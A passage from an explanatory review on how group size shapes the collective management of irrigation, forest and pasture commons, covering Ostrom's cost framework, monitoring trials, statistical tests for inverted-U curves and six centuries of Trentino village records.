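| Dayton-Johnson | 54 systems, Mexico; average 123 households | Households | Maintenance | No significant effect |
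| *Modes of Collective Action in Village Economies* | 186 households, Sri Lanka; median group of 126 | Households | Contributions of money and labour | No significant average effect |
| *Water Community* | 48 communities, Tamil Nadu; average 53 households | Group size | Cooperation | Worse |
| Fujita and colleagues | 42 associations, Philippines; average 374 households | Households, land, villages | Score for four activities | Worse for households and land, no effect for villages |
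| Takayama and colleagues | 104,523 communities, Japan | Farm households | Collective irrigation work | Inverted U |
| Meinzen-Dick and colleagues | 48 canal units, India; average 158 households | Land, villages | Organisation, maintenance | More organisation with more land, less maintenance with more villages |

Of the first seven studies, one found a peak, two found a decline and four had null results. The count excludes Meinzen-Dick and colleagues because they did not estimate the effect of the number of users.

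If there is a best size for irrigation groups, it probably differs from place to place and from task to task. The Philippine associations could be on the falling side of a single curve relating size to performance, and the null results could come from samples that straddle its peak. But a single curve is hard to reconcile with both Bardhan's finding that smaller groups did better in Tamil Nadu, where the average was 53 households, and Tang's finding of no relationship across groups of 7 to 300 users.

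The Japanese result deserves the most weight on the shape of the relationship between group size and collective work, because Takayama and colleagues had hundreds of times as many communities as any of the other studies had groups. They also observed the same communities repeatedly and used a method suited to outcomes in ranked categories. Collective irrigation work also depended on the area of rice land, the distance to market, the shares of non-farmers and elderly farmers, and social ties within the community.

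However, a sample that large can detect even a slight curve, so small and large communities may do only a little worse than mid-sized ones even though the inverted U is statistically reliable. Japanese farm communities also have their own history and irrigation institutions, so the size at which cooperation begins to decline there may not apply to new settlements in Sri Lanka or government-built canals in the Philippines.

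Irrigation groups may have to change how they are managed as they grow. *Trust or Control?* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 504 households that helped manage small irrigation works in Shaanxi, Gansu and Ningxia, in north-west China. Management based on control worked in both small and large groups, but management based on trust worked only in small ones. The survey covered only households that were already taking part, so it may understate how hard it is to involve the rest. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a growing group could avoid a decline by replacing informal trust with enforceable rules, and a comparison of canals that had already done so might find no effect of group size.

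## Why does the effect of size differ from one place to another?

Forest groups of several hundred households do well in the hills of Nepal, while irrigation communities in Tamil Nadu cooperated better when they were small. Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom argued in a 2004 review that such results need not conflict, because extra members make some parts of collective action harder and other parts easier. Members of a small group find it easier to trust one another and predict what others will do. A large group is better at raising money, labour and time. Whether a larger group does better overall depends on which of these the task needs more.

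### Different tasks for the same people

Suppose a village wants to keep animals off a meadow until July. This costs no money, but each household has to trust the others to hold back too. Ten households soon learn whom to trust, but this is much harder for 200. If the village instead has to fight its neighbours in court over a boundary, money matters more than trust, and 200 households can share the cost more easily than ten.

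Some Mexican herders change the size of their group with the task. *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity* describes dry grazing areas where whole *ejidos* had failed to manage their pasture together. The most effective groups that replaced them were extended families, who graze the land intensively for short periods. The rest of the time, several families combine their animals into a herd of 200 to 600 and take it to remote camps. Short grazing periods need close coordination, whereas a few herders can presumably look after everyone's animals at a distant camp.

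In Lesotho, a grazing association of eleven villages kept outsiders off its pastures quite successfully but was far less effective at making its own members follow grazing rules. The number of members was the same in both cases, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The state had granted the association exclusive rights, which gave it legal backing against outsiders but did not help it agree on limits for its own herds.

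An outside threat can also give people a reason to form a large group. In the Foni Brefet district of the Gambia, village leaders refused to divide a forest that several villages shared, because they feared drawing boundaries would start conflicts. The villages formed a joint association to keep out woodcutters from elsewhere. If each village had guarded its own section, woodcutters could have moved to the section with the weakest guard.

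Laboratory experiments suggest that the effect of group size also depends on the kind of good. According to *The Mode of Communication as a Driver*, contributions to a public good tend to rise with group size, but this does not happen in common-pool resource games, perhaps because the resource is scarce. A guarded forest provides both kinds of good, so an extra household can help pay the guard but also competes for the firewood.

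Poteete and Ostrom had two further reasons not to assume a fixed relationship between size and success. Researchers mean different things by size, so two studies of "large groups" may not be about the same thing. Institutions can also offset the effects of size, for example when a large group divides its work among smaller ones.

### Weighing the gains from a new rule against its costs

Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, describes the choice that users face when someone proposes a new rule, such as a limit on cutting. Each user compares what they expect to gain under the new rule with what they gain under the old one. The difference, Γ, has to exceed the sum of three costs:

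Γ > C₁ + C₂ + C₃

Here C₁ is the time and effort spent devising and agreeing on the rule, C₂ is the short-term cost of changing how one harvests, and C₃ is the long-term cost of monitoring and maintaining the system. If the costs exceed the gain for every user, nothing changes. If only some users would gain, the result depends on how the group makes decisions and how much power those users have.

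Ostrom does not specify how each cost changes with the number of users, but a simple example can show why the effect of size might differ between a forest and a canal. Suppose a new rule is worth 30 rupees a year to each household, and changing habits costs each household 5 rupees. Reaching agreement costs each household 0.1 rupees for every household in the group, because larger groups have longer meetings. In the forest, the households also share the 800-rupee cost of a guard. On the canal, farmers watch one another while they irrigate, so they need no guard.

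| Households | Cost of agreeing | Cost of changing habits | Share of guard's wage | Total in the forest | Total on the canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 80 | 86 | 6 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 26 | 10 |
| 90 | 9 | 5 | 8.9 | 22.9 | 14 |
| 200 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 25 |
| 300 | 30 | 5 | 2.7 | 37.7 | 35 |

In the forest, the rule is worth adopting for groups of 38 to 212 households. On the canal, it is worth adopting for any group of fewer than 250, and each household gains most in the smallest groups. As groups get larger, the gain per household therefore rises and then falls in the forest (an inverted U) but declines steadily on the canal, even though the cost of reaching agreement is the same in both.

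If K is the guard's wage and a is the cost of agreeing for each household in the group, the total cost per household in the forest is lowest at √(K/a) households, or about 89 in the example. If the guard's wage were four times as high, the best size would double to about 179. The best group size is therefore larger when a resource is more expensive to guard, provided the benefit per household covers the costs.

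The way a group makes decisions can also limit its size. Ostrom points out that users without a legal right to organise have to rely almost entirely on unanimity, because anyone who loses a vote could complain to the authorities. If each household has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, a group of ten would agree unanimously 82 per cent of the time, but a group of 100 only 13 per cent. Under majority voting, both groups would almost always pass the proposal. A government that recognises the group's right to decide by majority could therefore make a much larger group workable.

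In 2005, Ostrom called a curvilinear relationship the "better working hypothesis" because size has several effects that work against one another, but then added that size has no uniform effect and that researchers should study how it interacts with other factors. These statements are compatible if the curve is only a first guess about a place that nobody has yet studied, rather than a claim that every forest and canal has a curve, let alone the same best size.

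### What makes a resource cheap or expensive to watch

Ostrom (2009), in *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems*, names the number of users as one of ten factors that affect whether people organise to manage a resource. More users usually make it harder to meet and agree. But where a task is very demanding, such as monitoring extensive community forests in India, larger groups are better able to provide the labour and other resources. Ostrom proposes a middle range for the size of the territory, but no best number of users. People are unlikely to organise across a very large area because boundaries and use are hard to monitor, or across a very small one because it yields too little to justify the effort.

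The shape of a forest affects how much a larger group reduces each household's share of the guarding. Suppose four villages, each with 50 households, guard the boundaries of their own square forests of 100 hectares. Each boundary is 4 kilometres long, or 80 metres per household. If the villages jointly guard one square forest four times the size, the boundary is 8 kilometres long, or 40 metres per household. If each village's 100 hectares is instead a strip 100 metres wide, the boundary is about 404 metres per household, and joining the four strips end to end reduces it only to 401. The squares and the strips have the same number of households per hectare, so a study that recorded only households and area would miss this difference.

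Monitoring can take almost no extra effort on a canal where farmers take turns. The farmer whose turn comes next has to go to the field anyway, and loses water if the previous farmer continues too long. Each farmer needs to watch only one other, whether 10 or 40 share the branch. But watching the previous farmer doesn't help if somebody upstream takes water out of sight, which is one reason for dividing a large system into smaller units.

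Resources that move are harder to manage. Ostrom expects people to organise less often around wildlife or an unregulated river than around trees or a lake. Rules are also easier to enforce when violations are visible. Lobster fishers can easily enforce a ban on catching females with eggs, because the eggs are attached to the outside of the body, but the same ban is harder to enforce for fish that carry their eggs inside. A large group could therefore find lobsters easier to protect than fish, even with the same boats and members.

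Unpredictable resources may favour larger groups for a reason unrelated to guarding. Herders sometimes share a wider area because rain may miss any one pasture. If five pastures each had an independent, even chance of enough rain, all five would fail together in only about 3 per cent of years. A family with one pasture would go short in half of all years. Neighbouring pastures tend to have similar weather, so the real advantage of sharing would be smaller.

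Even a large forest can be fairly easy to monitor if the monitors live in it. In the Echuya Forest in Uganda, the government asked members of an Abayanda community living there to monitor harvesting, which was allowed on only one day a week. Anyone harvesting on another day was breaking the rules, so monitors did not have to measure how much each person took. Ostrom reports that researchers found signs of illegal harvesting in about 20 per cent of Echuya's sample plots, compared with more than 70 per cent in three other government forests. However, Echuya is mostly bamboo and may have attracted fewer charcoal burners and timber cutters even without monitoring.

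A study of 178 forest user groups in twelve countries gives broader evidence that monitoring matters. Groups that regularly monitored the forest and punished rule-breaking had better forests, whether or not they were formally organised, depended heavily on the forest or had strong social ties. If monitoring caused the difference, a large group wastes its main advantage when it doesn't monitor regularly, and a small group can overcome its main weakness if it is able to patrol with few resources. But a group may also patrol more because its forest is in good condition and worth protecting.

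These arguments lead to different predictions about the effect of adding users to a resource. The predictions in the table below assume that the resource's area is fixed, so they don't depend on groups with bigger forests having more money.

| Situation | Fixed cost of monitoring to users | Mutual monitoring | Size of resource | Outside threat | Predicted effect of more users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
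| Farmers take turns on one canal branch | Low | Easy | Small | Weak | Negative, because agreement becomes harder |
| A small wood lies in view of the houses, but outsiders raid it | Low | Easy | Small | Strong | Positive until there are enough people to confront outsiders |
| Members cut illegally in a large, remote forest | High | Hard | Large | Weak | Inverted U |
| Other villages raid a large, remote forest | High | Hard | Large | Strong | Positive over a wider range |
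| The government pays for patrols in a large forest | Low | Hard | Large | Weak | Flat or negative |

### Rules that change the limits

Some forest user groups in Nepal have two tiers of membership. Households far from the forest pay in cash, which the group spends on guards. Suppose 120 households live close enough to help protect a forest and 80 live too far away. If each distant household pays 20 rupees, they raise 1,600 rupees, which would have paid a guard for eight months at the wages in Kumaon. Distance would normally make these households less useful members, but their payments provide money that the nearby households may lack.

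The rule works only if the forest is worth at least 20 rupees a year to the distant households and the guard can turn away those who do not pay. The rule also has to seem fair. Ostrom cites a study of eighteen forest groups in Nepal in which differences in wealth, location and culture had no measured effect on collective action. Members with different amounts of land or money tended to accept rules that divided benefits in the same proportions as duties. For example, a distant household that pays half as much as a nearby one might accept half as much firewood.

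Large groups can also split into subgroups, as Raniswara does in Nepal, or small groups can join a federation that handles only the tasks they share. Ostrom calls such layers "nested enterprises". In a long-lasting irrigation system, representatives of the main branches might divide the water among the branches, while farmers on each branch decide how to split their share.

Nesting sharply reduces the number of pairs of people who have to deal with one another. A single group of 300 households contains 44,850 possible pairs. Ten groups of 30 contain 4,350 pairs in total, and their ten representatives add another 45. If the difficulty of coordination depends on the number of pairs, nesting cuts it by about 90 per cent. Free riding is still possible, because each branch may hope that the other nine will repair the main canal, but it is much easier for ten branches to notice which of them has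 not contributed than it is for 300 households.

Subgroups may also help by reducing anonymity. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* links cooperation to low anonymity, since people have to know one another to tell who belongs. A household in a large association may know everyone in its own subgroup and need to recognise only the leaders of the others. Trust may then depend on the size of the subgroup, while the ability to hire a guard may depend on the size of the whole association.

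Visible boundaries can make monitoring easier for a group of the same size, because a guard who finds someone cutting trees beside a boundary marker does not first have to prove where the forest begins. In one region of Uganda, forest reserves have kept the boundaries set by an agreement in 1900. People marked them with stone cairns and planted particular species of tree in the cairns. Local elders took part in the original marking, and residents help to renew it about every two decades.

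Outside funding is riskier because, although it can pay for a guard that a small group could not afford, it can also encourage officials to make a group too large. In Nepal, farmers who build and maintain their own canals tend to keep the irrigated area small, because they do the work themselves and want a reliable supply. Government engineers seeking money from donors have a reason to include more farmers, since each one adds to the expected benefits in the funding application. Few people check those estimates once the money arrives. Farmers in the enlarged area may not get the water they expected, and are more likely to steal water and less likely to help with maintenance.

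The larger groups in such a system would do worse not only because of their numbers but also because the engineers would have spread the same water over more fields. This is one reason Ostrom lists easy access to outside money among the threats to groups that manage their own resources. Work may also stop when the money runs out. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* reports that many environmental monitoring programmes ended when their funding did.

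### Randomised trials in six countries

Monitoring costs can explain the effect of group size only if monitoring changes how people use a resource. Experiments can show whether it does, but the comparison of 178 forest groups cannot. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, reports coordinated trials that introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others.

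Purohit, in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a summary of the trials, describes how they differed by country:

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Comparison communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
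| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In every country except China, the programme began with community workshops. Organisers then trained local monitors and paid them to report each month or quarter for at least a year. Residents received the findings through leaflets or meetings. The researchers measured forest loss, water pollution or water use, depending on the country, and surveyed residents at the end.

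Monitoring modestly reduced resource use and modestly increased users' knowledge and satisfaction. It reduced use most where the original problem was most severe. In five of the countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities in the programme monitored their resource in every quarter. People's willingness to protect the resource themselves did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru. Slough and colleagues attribute this difference to the institutions that communities already had.

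The trials strengthen the evidence for one part of the explanation for the effect of group size, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the monitored communities simply had better resources to begin with. But the researchers randomised monitoring, not the number of users. They also paid the monitors, so small communities did not have to raise the money themselves. The results therefore show what can happen when someone else covers the fixed cost of monitoring, but not whether small communities benefit most from this.

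The evidence from Brazil comes closest to testing the other side of the argument, the difficulty of coordination. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* examines why few of the 80 communities in the programme kept up the monitoring. Communities were less likely to take part if coordination was difficult, either among their leaders or among residents. Large communities may have this problem more often, but two rival leaders can also cause it in a community of 20 households. Purohit adds that the partner organisations had a weaker local presence in Brazil and that the monitoring equipment did not work everywhere.

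### Satellites, phones and meters

Technology can lower a village's monitoring costs by spreading part of them over many villages. One satellite system can search a whole region for forest clearing. Villagers can then go straight to a new clearing, which they might otherwise have to walk through the entire forest to find.

In *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) report that early deforestation alerts from the Amazon rarely reach the people most directly affected. Their programme in Peru, one of the six trials, brought the alerts to indigenous communities and trained and paid community members to investigate the alerts.

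Communities in the programme lost an average of 8.4 hectares less tree cover than the comparison communities in the first year and 3.3 hectares less in the second, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). The Rainforest Foundation (2021) gives the reductions as 52 and 21 per cent. Together, these figures imply that a typical comparison community lost about 16 hectares each year. The programme made a substantial difference at first, but the effect was less than half as large in the second year. Two years are too few to tell whether the effect was fading or varied by chance.

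If alerts cut the cost of guarding in the forest example above from 800 rupees to 200, the range of workable group sizes would widen from 38–212 households to 9–241. The lower limit would fall by three-quarters, while the upper limit would rise by only about 14 per cent. Cheaper monitoring should therefore mainly help small groups, as would a partial grant towards a guard's wage.

This applies only to damage that a satellite can detect, such as a cleared hectare of trees, and not to a family carrying home too much grass. Even after an alert, someone has to identify the offender and persuade a court to impose a fine. Communities in the Himalayas, where much of the rule-breaking involves fodder and firewood, would still need people on the ground.

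Phones and meters have similar limits. In Brazil, monitors sent reports by text message and measured water levels with sensors, and researchers used wells' electricity consumption to track how much water communities pumped. An electricity reading at a shared well can show that a community is using too much water, but not which household is responsible. Metering each household would make exclusion easier, but the total cost would grow with the number of households, so a large group would lose its usual advantage of sharing one fixed cost.

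### Which results would count against this explanation?

To test fairly whether circumstances determine if size helps, hurts or does nothing, researchers have to measure monitoring costs and outside threats before looking at which groups succeeded. Otherwise, they could credit money when large forest groups do well and blame mistrust when they do badly, and no result could prove the explanation wrong. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) describes a better approach, in which researchers turn such conditions into hypotheses and test them.

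If the cost of a guard holds small groups back, outside support that pays for one should help them more than it helps mid-sized groups. Researchers could test this with the six-country trials by comparing the effect of monitoring in communities of different sizes. If small communities benefited no more than others, that would count against the explanation, provided that they had faced similar problems beforehand and had not already been monitoring cheaply.

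Another test would be to follow the same groups as they deal with different tasks. Larger groups should have a greater advantage in court cases and in keeping outsiders away than in limiting their own members' harvests. The grazing association in Lesotho fits this prediction. If studies of many associations found that size affected both kinds of task equally, differences in the need for money and trust could not explain why results vary from place to place.

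Ostrom's ten factors make testing harder. Even if each were only high or low, they would form 1,024 combinations, far more than the 279 councils in the largest Kumaon survey. A researcher who chose among the ten after seeing the results would nearly always find one that seemed to explain them. Monitoring cost and outside threats are a better place to start because both are measurable and give clear predictions.

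Where farmers can easily watch one another along a canal, small groups should do at least as well as mid-sized ones, yet in Japan collective irrigation work was highest in mid-sized communities. Small communities there may have too few people to clean a long canal. To support that explanation, researchers would have to show that small communities do worse mainly where they have more canal per household.

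Monitoring costs cannot be the only reason why small groups sometimes do worse. In the Wolong reserve, groups of about nine households did best, even though the government paid for patrols and so small groups did not have to fund a guard.

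## Is the curve real, or a product of how it is measured?

Any explanation of why mid-sized groups do best depends on the pattern being real. Researchers usually look for a curve by adding the square of group size to a regression, which can show a decline among large groups where there is none. Group size can also depend on how well a group manages its resource, which may create a curve or hide one. Stricter tests give more support for an improvement from very small to mid-sized groups than for a decline among larger ones.

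### Why a squared term is not enough

Suppose a forest's condition improves by one point every time the number of households doubles. Groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 households score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so larger groups always do better. But the best-fitting curve with a squared term peaks at about 14 households and then falls slightly. Such a curve cannot level off, so once it bends to match the slowing rise, it has to turn down somewhere, and here it does so before the data end.

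Researchers often conclude that they have found an inverted U if the squared term is statistically significant and the peak lies within the range of their data. The economists Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, a paper that a journal published in 2010, argue that this is too weak. If the outcome is a + b·n + c·n², where n is group size, the slope at any size is b + 2c·n. An inverted U requires the outcome to be rising at the smallest size and falling at the largest:

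b + 2c·n(smallest) > 0 and b + 2c·n(largest) < 0

Each slope has to pass its own one-sided test. At the usual 5 per cent level, the slope must have the expected sign and be at least about 1.65 times its standard error. An equivalent test is whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the peak lies entirely within the range of the data.

Lind and Mehlum's example is the relationship between income and inequality in 29 countries. Both coefficients are nearly three times their standard errors, but the slope among the richest countries is only 1.85 times its standard error. The decline in inequality therefore passes the test by a much smaller margin than the coefficients suggest.

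### Testing the slopes in Wolong

In the forest-cover model of Yang and colleagues, the coefficients are 0.0072 for group size and −0.00106 for its square. Group size is measured relative to the average of 5.32 households per parcel. The peak is therefore 0.0072 / (2 × 0.00106), or 3.4 households, above that average, which matches the reported peak of about nine households. The slope at a group size of n households is 0.0072 − 2 × 0.00106 × (n − 5.32).

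The standard error of the curve's slope depends on the correlation between the errors in two coefficients, the one on group size and the one on its square. Yang and colleagues do not report this correlation. The coefficient on group size rises from 0.002 in their straight-line model to 0.0072 when the square is added, which implies a correlation of roughly −0.65. The table gives the results for this value and for every possible correlation.

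| Households guarding the parcel | Slope (percentage points per extra household) | Slope ÷ standard error, any correlation | Slope ÷ standard error, correlation of −0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | 2.1 or more | 2.3 |
| 12 | −0.7 | 0.7 to 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 14 | −1.1 | 0.9 to 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 16 | −1.5 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 1.8 |

The rise among the smallest groups passes the test whatever the correlation is. The fall probably passes too at 16 households, but only narrowly, and only two parcels had more than 14. It is borderline at 14 households and fails at 12. With the same correlation, the 90 per cent interval for the peak runs from about six households to about fourteen, so nine is only a rough estimate.

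Another check, which leaves out the parcels guarded by 15 and 16 households, is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues report negative values for both the linear and squared terms. The linear term's minus sign is probably a misprint, since removing two of 151 parcels is unlikely to reverse an estimate that was about two standard errors above zero. If the sign is correct, the peak would move below the average of five households.

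The curve for patrolling effort does better. Its slope at 16 households passes the test if the correlation between the two coefficients is negative, as it almost certainly is when a sample has many small groups and few large ones. There is still the other doubt about the effort figures, that households counted their walk to the parcel as work.

### Two lines instead of a curve

The test of slopes still assumes that the true relationship follows a squared equation. In *Two Lines* (2018), the behavioural scientist Simonsohn shows that tests based on this equation can find an inverted U every time when the true relationship rises quickly and then more slowly, as in the doubling example above. Simonsohn proposes fitting one straight line to the smaller values and another to the larger ones. The data show an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls and both slopes are significant.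 In the doubling example, both lines would rise.

The hard part is deciding where to divide the data. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the break to shift data from the line with stronger evidence to the line with weaker evidence. The lines do not have to meet, since each measures only the average slope on its side, and forcing them to meet can produce false curves. Simonsohn added a correction to *Two-lines* (2017), a post introducing the test, after a reader, Yair Heller, found a case in which the test wrongly reported a curve about 20 per cent of the time. The error arose because the data were noisier on one side of the break, and standard errors that allow for this fixed it.

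Researchers have not settled on a best test. Ganz (2022), in *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood*, compares three models, which allow no turn, exactly one turn and several turns. In more than 200,000 simulated data sets, this method produced fewer false curves than the two-lines test and missed fewer real ones.

Samples with few large groups are especially likely to mislead. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, re-examined a study of 188 employees that had found creativity to be highest at moderate AI use. Thirty-eight per cent of the employees were near the bottom of the scale for AI use, and fewer than 10 per cent were near the top. When Simonsohn removed the lowest users, the apparent decline in creativity among the heaviest users disappeared, even though their data were all still included. The decline was a by-product of fitting the equation to a steep rise in creativity at the low end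 of the scale.

Wolong has the same imbalance, but its curve remains after a similar check that removes the single-household parcels, where the estimated rise is steepest. Yang and colleagues also added the cube of group size, which lets the curve fall less steeply than it rises, and found that it made no difference. With so few large groups, though, that test could have detected only a large departure from a symmetric curve. The two-lines test would be more informative, and anyone with the parcel data could run it.

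The Kumaon study has hardly enough data to fit a second line for larger groups, since only three councils had more than 100 households. Yang and colleagues criticise it for plotting collective action against group size without controlling for other factors. That is slightly harsh, because the study did include a check on forest area, and a sample of 28 councils would have allowed little more.

### Totals and averages have different shapes

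The choice of outcome can also produce a curve. Suppose each household gives 40 rupees a year minus 0.2 rupees for every household in the group. A group of 10 raises 380 rupees, a group of 100 raises 2,000 and a group of 190 raises 380 again. The total follows an inverted U, even though the contribution per household falls steadily as the group grows.

Total budgets can therefore follow an inverted U even if, as Olson claimed, people contribute less in larger groups. The number of households cannot fully explain the Kumaon result, because contributions per household were also higher in medium-sized villages than in small ones. In Nepal, Varughese rated the activity of whole groups, so the largest associations' high ratings may reflect how many members they had rather than how much each member did.

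The total amount matters more for a fixed cost, such as a guard's wage, while the amount per household matters more for work that grows with the group, such as cleaning a longer canal.

### When success determines size

Comparisons of groups usually treat size as a cause, but endogenous group size can distort them in several ways:

| What happens | How it distorts a comparison |
|---|---|
| Successful groups attract or admit members | Large groups look better than their size alone would make them |
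| Failing groups lose members | Small groups look worse |
| Groups with rich resources refuse newcomers | Small groups look better |
| Large groups in difficulty split up | The decline among large groups disappears |

Suppose there are ten groups of 300 households, and six of them are struggling. Each of the six splits into two groups of 150. A researcher who arrives ten years later finds four groups of 300, all doing well, and concludes that large groups have no particular problem, even though six of the original ten failed at that size. If the twelve new groups also work well, the comparison shows no effect of size.

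The resource itself can also determine group size. *Market access and community size influence pastoral management*, a study of herders in the Bolivian Andes, found that herds from larger communities spent longer on shared wetland pastures. Larger communities might overuse their pastures, but communities were also larger where there was more pasture, which can support longer grazing. The model could not separate the two explanations.

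These problems largely don't affect Wolong, because officials assigned households to parcels there. The same is true of the Sri Lankan settlement scheme to the extent that a lottery placed its farmers. The problems are more likely to affect comparisons of long-established groups that choose their own members.

### Six centuries of villages in Trentino

*Group size in social-ecological systems* (Casari and Tagliapietra, 2018) covers a much longer period. It examines communities in Trentino, a mountainous region of northern Italy, that managed forests and pastures together under written charters. Average group size stayed stable for about six centuries, while the region's population more than doubled, from roughly 83,000 in 1312 to 229,000 in 1810. The average group had 176 people and the median 140, according to *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*, the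 same researchers' summary in Atlas of Science.

The evidence is 248 documents from 156 communities, dated between 1249 and 1801, that list who attended a village assembly. Each household normally sent one person. Casari and Tagliapietra describe in their *Supporting Information* how they estimated group size from attendance. If 30 people attended and the quorum was two-thirds, the community could have had 30 to 45 households. They assumed that attendance was halfway between the quorum and 100 per cent, which gives 36 households, and multiplied by 4.5 people per household to get 162 people.

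The figure of 4.5 people per household is an average of very different counts. Households averaged 5.3 people in 19 villages in 1620 but only 3.5 in 25 villages in 1717. The same 36 households would have contained about 192 people at the first figure and 127 at the second. Because Casari and Tagliapietra used 4.5 throughout, their result concerns the number of households, which averaged about 39, rather than the number of people.

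The "stable" average group size may still have changed somewhat. In one of the models, the estimated trend over 500 years is a fall of about two people, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 67 to a rise of 62. The data still clearly rule out growth in line with the region's population, which would have added well over 100 people to the average group.

### Did groups move towards 150 people?

Some communities appear in the records more than once, so Casari and Tagliapietra could compare the sizes of 92 groups with their next recorded sizes. Among the smaller half, 73 per cent stayed the same size or grew, compared with 34 per cent of the larger half. The dividing line between growing and shrinking was about 150 people, or 33 households. Casari and Tagliapietra conclude that groups tended to return to this size, partly because communities that had grown too large split.

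Counting errors could produce much the same pattern. If poor attendance makes a village look small in one record, it will probably look larger in the next, even if nobody has moved. If each village's two recorded sizes were drawn independently from the same distribution, 75 per cent of the smaller half and 25 per cent of the larger half would appear to grow, which is close to what the records show. Villages did split, but we cannot tell from these percentages how much of the movement was real.

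Casari and Tagliapietra explain splitting with a simple model. Running a group involves a fixed cost, F, and a coordination cost, which they set, for illustration, at the square of the number of members. One group of n members costs F + n², and two groups of half the size cost 2F + n²/2, so splitting is cheaper once n exceeds √(2F). If F is 20,000, that threshold is 200 members. The cost per member is lowest at about 141 members, and is the same in one group of 200 as in two groups of 100. Growing communities would then mostly have between 100 and 200 members, even if nobody knew the best size.

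*A threshold hypothesis of institutional change* (Tagliapietra, 2013) found that some large groups, instead of splitting, divided their work among several layers within one organisation, as the Raniswara association does in Nepal.

The researchers attribute the limit more to social causes than to the land. Forest-rich and pasture-rich communities were almost the same size, which is good evidence that the type of resource mattered little. The evidence on social diversity is weaker. The researchers measured diversity as the chance that two attendants had different surnames, and found that larger groups were more diverse. But the maximum possible value under their formula is 90 per cent for an assembly of ten and 99 per cent for an assembly of 100, so some of the relationship comes from the formula itself.

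Two possible reasons have been proposed for a limit near 150 people. One is that people can keep track of only about that many relationships (the social brain hypothesis), and the other is that collective decisions become too difficult. The match with 150 depends on household size, since about 33 households would contain 117 people at 3.5 per household and 183 at 5.5. Only one person per household normally attended the assemblies, so they were far smaller than 150, and the difficulty of deciding together seems unlikely to come from a limit on how many people the voters could know.

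Casari and Tagliapietra also compiled 84 records of other commons, mostly fisheries and irrigation systems, with a median of 109 users. The median looks similar to Trentino's, but the records often count only fishers or farmers rather than everyone in their households, and group sizes range from 10 to 5,000.

### How villages closed their membership

As well as splitting groups, villages could keep them small by changing the rules on who had a right to the commons. The Trentino figures count only people with that right. *From open to closed societies* (Casari, Lisciandra and Saral, 2025) traces such rule changes across more than 300 communities in the region. At first, both sons and daughters inherited membership. Over several centuries many villages excluded women, as the Fiemme valley did in 1573, and the old rule returned only in 1807, under Napoleon.

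The researchers explain the exclusion by differences in wealth between villages. A household could use the commons if either spouse was a member, so a man from a poor village could gain access to a rich village's forest by marrying a woman from there. As the population grew, more men had reason to do this. Once women could no longer pass on membership, such a man gained no access by moving in. Women who married into the village replaced those who married out, which kept the number of member households roughly constant.

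In the paper's model, a rich village closes to newcomers when it would lose more by admitting them than by treating its own daughters unequally. Closure then spreads, because the migrants it turns away go to the villages that are still open. Closure also harms neighbours, who lose a place to go after a fire or a famine.

These rules make it risky to treat small size as a cause of good management. A village with a rich forest had the most reason to limit its membership, so a researcher could find that small groups have better forests even if their size did nothing to improve the forests.

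Group size can still change after a commons closes its membership, however. A commons in Nonantola, on the plain south of Trentino, shut out new families in 1584, according to *Y‐chromosome variability and genetic history of Commons from Northern Italy*. By 2009 it had 2,814 members and 765 hectares. The nearby commons of Sant'Agata Bolognese, with a similar history and 553 hectares, had only 237 members in 2011.

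### What a stable size can show

The Trentino records show that groups of about 150 people could manage common land for centuries. They do not show that this size was best for the forests, because Casari and Tagliapietra had no measure of forest condition. In their model, they assume that organised groups of every size use the land equally well and differ only in what they cost to run. Their sample also includes only communities that had an assembly and left documents, so it provides little evidence about very small groups that managed without either.

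If groups usually split before they break down, a survey of existing groups will miss these failures and find no decline among the large ones, even if size caused the splits. This could explain some of the flat results in irrigation. The decline should remain visible where groups cannot easily change size. Wolong and Kumaon fit this idea, since officials set the groups in Wolong and history largely determined them in Kumaon. Two places are too few to confirm it, but researchers could test it by asking the neighbours of large groups whether they had once belonged to the same group.

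### Do the peaks fit together?

| Place | Size with the best results | Sizes studied | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolong, China | 8 or 9 households | 1 to 16 households | Peak in patrol days per household and in forest gain |
| Kumaon, India | 61 to 80 households | 10 to 175 households | Peak in meetings and money raised |
| Trentino, Italy | About 39 households (176 people) | 248 assemblies | Average size of lasting groups, not a peak in performance |
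| Japan | Middle of the range | 104,523 communities | Peak in collective irrigation work |
| Hills of Nepal | No peak; largest groups most active | 26 to 750 households | Collective activity and forest trend |
| Tamil Nadu and the Philippines | No peak; smaller groups did better | Averages of 53 and 374 households | Cooperation in irrigation |
| Sámi winter pastures, Norway | No peak; fewer groups did better | Number of herding groups | Sustainability of grazing |

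The last row comes from *Community-Based Management* (Hausner, Fauchald and Jernsletten, 2012), which found that reindeer herders managed small pastures shared by few groups more sustainably than larger ones. The row counts groups of herders, not households, so it is only loosely comparable with the other rows.

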